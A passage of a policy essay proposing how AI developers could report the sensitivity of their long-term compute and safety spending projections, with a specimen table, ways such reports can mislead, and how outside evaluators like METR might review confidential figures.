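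The company should estimate the losses from delay for several start dates, because they rarely rise evenly, and should state them in work not done as well as in money. When a projection changes, the company should show how much of the change comes from new data, new assumptions, new definitions and the passage of time. OpenAI revised its projections without giving such a breakdown.

Last, the report should include the company's forecasting record. Saltelli and colleagues point out that weather forecasters have improved their models by testing millions of forecasts against reality. A company making 20-year projections will never have that many tests, but it can run a few. Epoch AI used data up to 2022 to predict how many large models developers would release in 2024, and was wrong by five models on average across four compute thresholds. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5.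 For these tests, Epoch AI extended the past trend in training compute and left out the investment assumptions, so the results give little support to the $200bn cluster in its median scenario. A company should therefore compare its projected growth rates, prices and safety share with what happened, as well as its totals, since two errors can cancel out and leave a total correct.

### A specimen for the illustrative developer

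The specimen uses the earlier calculations and adds a few figures for the date when growth slows and for spending in year 0. It rounds compute totals to the nearest $10bn.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to approve the 20-year compute and safety plan |
| Conclusions | Compute is affordable, at about $1,650bn against a limit of $2,000bn. The safety plan has enough money, at about $99bn against a need of $75bn. Both figures are projections, not forecasts. |
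| Definitions | Compute means all compute spending in years 1 to 20, undiscounted. The safety share is safety compute divided by all compute spending. Work that serves safety and capability equally counts as capability. Staff pay is excluded. |
| Held fixed | Year-0 spending of $10bn, because invoices confirm it. A figure 22% higher would make compute unaffordable, and one 25% lower would leave the safety plan short. |
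| Combined cases | Growth of 27% and then 7% costs $2,080bn, which is unaffordable. Growth of 20% and then 0% leaves $56bn for safety, which is too little. If all growth rates in the ranges below are equally likely and independent, compute is unaffordable in about 24% of cases. |
| Structural alternatives | If growth falls evenly from 25% to 5%, compute costs $1,510bn and both conclusions hold. If growth never slows, compute costs $4,290bn. |
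| Changes since last report | The last report assumed that growth would slow after year 9, which gave $1,430bn. The later date explains the whole increase. |
| Past projections | No projected year has ended. The first test will be year 1, with $12.5bn of compute and $0.75bn for safety. |

| Driver and central value | Range tested (all management judgement) | Total compute | Safety spending | A conclusion reverses |
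|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-decade growth, 25% | 20% to 30% | $1,130bn to $2,370bn | $68bn to $142bn | Above 27.6% or below 21.3% |
| Last year of fast growth, year 10 | Year 8 to year 12 | $1,240bn to $2,140bn | $74.7bn to $128bn | Year 12 or later, or year 8 or earlier |
| Later growth, 5% | 0% to 10% | $1,350bn to $2,050bn | $81bn to $123bn | Above 9.5% or below −2% |
| Safety share, 6% | 3% to 12% | No effect | $49bn to $197bn | Below 4.6% |

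The drivers are in order of their effect on total compute. For safety spending, the safety share comes first.

| When the developer starts raising its safety share to reach 12% over the 20 years | Share needed from then on | Safety spending by end of year 5 | Safety spending by end of year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 12% | $12.3bn | $114.7bn |
| After 5 years | 12.4% | $6.2bn | $112.0bn |
| After 10 years | 14.0% | $6.2bn | $100.7bn |
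| After 15 years | 20.3% | $6.2bn | $57.4bn |

The outcome depends critically on when growth slows. If fast growth ends two years early, the safety plan falls just short, and if it ends two years late, the developer can't afford its compute. A board that read only the two conclusions would think the plan is much safer than it is.

Readers who find even three tables too many can get most of what they need from the conclusions and the last column of the list of drivers. The company can put its other tests in an appendix, and it should publish the spreadsheet so that outsiders can rerun the calculation. A longer report is not necessarily more open, because a company could bury a weak assumption under hundreds of harmless ones. Saltelli and colleagues note that critics of one US proposal on risk assessment saw its transparency requirements as a way to bog regulators down. Very large models have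 a similar problem. Saltelli told the Catalan university UOC (2020) that some become so big and slow that nobody can study their properties.

### How a complete report can still mislead

A company can fill in all ten items and still give a false impression. To catch this, the 2012 paper by Saltelli and colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing, a set of seven rules for examining how people build and use a model, as well as whether its calculations are right. The paper's title comes from a novel in which a priest uses Latin to confuse a parishioner, and the paper argues that modellers sometimes use mathematics in the same way. The 2020 paper, a manifesto written by 22 authors during disputes over Covid-19 models, reduced the advice to five principles.

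Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, report that the European Commission and SAPEA, a science advice body run by European academies, recommend sensitivity auditing. Lo Piano and colleagues apply its seven rules to school tests, nutrition, water management and food security, and find serious gaps in other people's work in each case. They don't measure whether an audit led to a better decision, so the rules are best treated as a list of good questions.

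The easiest way to mislead is to choose narrow ranges. If the illustrative developer tested first-decade growth only from 23% to 27%, every result in that row would support its plan. The safety model for Yucca Mountain, a proposed US store for radioactive waste, also used too narrow a range. The model had 286 sub-models and assumed that water seeped through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Evidence from the site later suggested about three metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the range. Part of the error came from the model's structure, which treated the rock as uniform when it had cracks.

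Saltelli and colleagues recommend the economist Edward Leamer's test, under which a conclusion is sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the range of results is still narrow enough to be useful. A reader can compare each range of assumptions with the company's past errors. A company whose five-year projection has just moved by 43% can't credibly test a range of plus or minus 10%. Ranges can also be too wide. Lo Piano and colleagues note that people sometimes exaggerate uncertainty to defeat a regulator, and a developer could do the same to argue that nobody can say how much safety work it needs.

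A company can also test only assumptions that don't affect the conclusions. Dutch researchers call this "lampposting", after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there. For example, a company could vary the developer's later growth from 3% to 7% and its year-0 spending by 10% in either direction, one at a time. The resulting table would look respectable, but neither conclusion would change.

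A sensitivity report should list the projection's assumptions before testing any of them, and outsiders should help rank them. Researchers did this with a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines caused 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year. They found 35 assumptions, and a workshop of experts ranked them by likely influence. The most influential ones also tended to have the weakest support, including the assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all. The most problematic were hidden in figures the modellers had taken from other fields. Nvidia's share of compute spending is a similarly hidden assumption, since Goldman Sachs gives it only in a source note.

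When scenarios come without probabilities, readers may supply their own. Someone who sees low, central and high totals of $930bn, $1,650bn and $2,970bn may conclude that the developer has a one-in-three chance of exceeding its limit. The simulation gave 24%, and that figure depends on ranges chosen by judgement. Epoch AI's conservative scenario combines low investment with a high concentration of compute. The caveat that this combination isn't necessarily likely is in a note, so readers who look only at the chart will miss it.

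Saltelli and colleagues suggest treating the choice of scenario as a variable in a single analysis, which requires the analyst to weight each scenario. If the company has no basis for a weight, it should say so and rely on switching values. The manifesto approvingly quotes the US epidemiologist Anthony Fauci telling a politician, "there is no number-answer to your question".

Readers may also mistake the central case for a forecast. The manifesto cites a model that projected 510,000 Covid-19 deaths in the UK if the government did nothing. When the modellers varied only one assumption, the projection ranged from 410,000 to 550,000, but the single figure looked precise to two digits. A company should print the range and the word "projection" wherever the central figure appears, including in its press release.

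The objection about false precision is strongest here. Nobody knows what a company will spend in year 20, and a table of numbers can suggest otherwise. But a company that signs contracts into the 2040s has already acted on some view of the 2040s, and publishing a wide range shows how uncertain that view is. Rounding also helps, but rounding to the nearest $100bn would be too coarse for the specimen, because a total of $2,050bn could then look the same as the $2,000bn limit.

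Lawyers will worry that investors could use a published projection against the company if it proves wrong. That risk is highest around a first share sale, when the legal safe harbour doesn't apply, so OpenAI has a reason to wait. Publishing nothing carries risks too, as the two lawsuits against Oracle suggest. Connor and colleagues expect future disputes to depend partly on whether forward-looking figures correspond to cash that a company will receive. A company that had published its switching values, with specific warnings, could answer that question better than one that had published only a contract total.

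Relabelling is harder to detect because the arithmetic stays correct. The same research can give a safety share of 4% or 16%, depending on how a developer classifies work with two purposes. Even under Anthropic's rule for ties, a company could move a project from "equal" to "mainly safety". It could also shrink the total. Lo Piano and colleagues describe a parallel in the PISA school tests, where some countries exceeded the organisers' limit on exclusions by leaving out more than 5% of potential participants, such as recent immigrants and pupils with special needs. The published margins of error did not reflect these exclusions.

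Auditors should check which projects are counted as safety work before they check the percentages. A company should publish its safety share under both a strict and a broad definition, and when it changes a definition, it should recalculate the figures for earlier years. Outsiders should also review a random sample of the projects closest to the boundary between safety and other work, though the company would find it hard to allow this without showing them confidential work.

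### What to publish and what to show only to reviewers

Anthropic gives confidentiality as a reason for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes some compute and training information as commercially sensitive. The concern is legitimate, because a supplier that knew how much a shortage would cost a developer could charge more, and could use a switching value for compute prices to estimate how much more.

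Much of a sensitivity report would reveal little confidential information. Anthropic has already published its total commitments and its safety share for one week, and definitions, growth ranges and the cost of delay are no more revealing than those. The company could publish the one-page version and show reviewers the contract terms, internal forecasts and project lists behind it. The reviewers could then check things the public can't, such as whether the published growth range matches the one management uses.

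Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows how this might work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

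Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that evaluators can publicly challenge |
| Third, used by METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

A review of a sensitivity report would need at least the second level, because a company that could block publication could hide a finding that its ranges were too narrow.

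Reviewers can also show which findings readers have to take on trust. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of a February 2026 Anthropic risk report, METR tries to mark each conclusion that draws on non-public evidence. It also notes that Anthropic's report relies heavily on such evidence. Reviewers of a spending projection could likewise mark each driver that relies on non-public evidence.

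Independence is the main weakness of these arrangements. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but Reuters reports that experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as an employee. He thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the weaker White House accord.

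Evaluators of this kind could monitor how a company divides its compute, as Anthropic plans. Judging whether the company can afford a take-or-pay contract requires skills closer to a financial auditor's. A company would probably need both kinds of reviewer, working from the same definitions and totals. A regulator could also receive the full version, much as the EU's AI Office already receives confidential timelines for more dangerous models, and could compare companies' assumptions. Only someone who had seen all the plans would notice if every developer assumed it would win most of the market.
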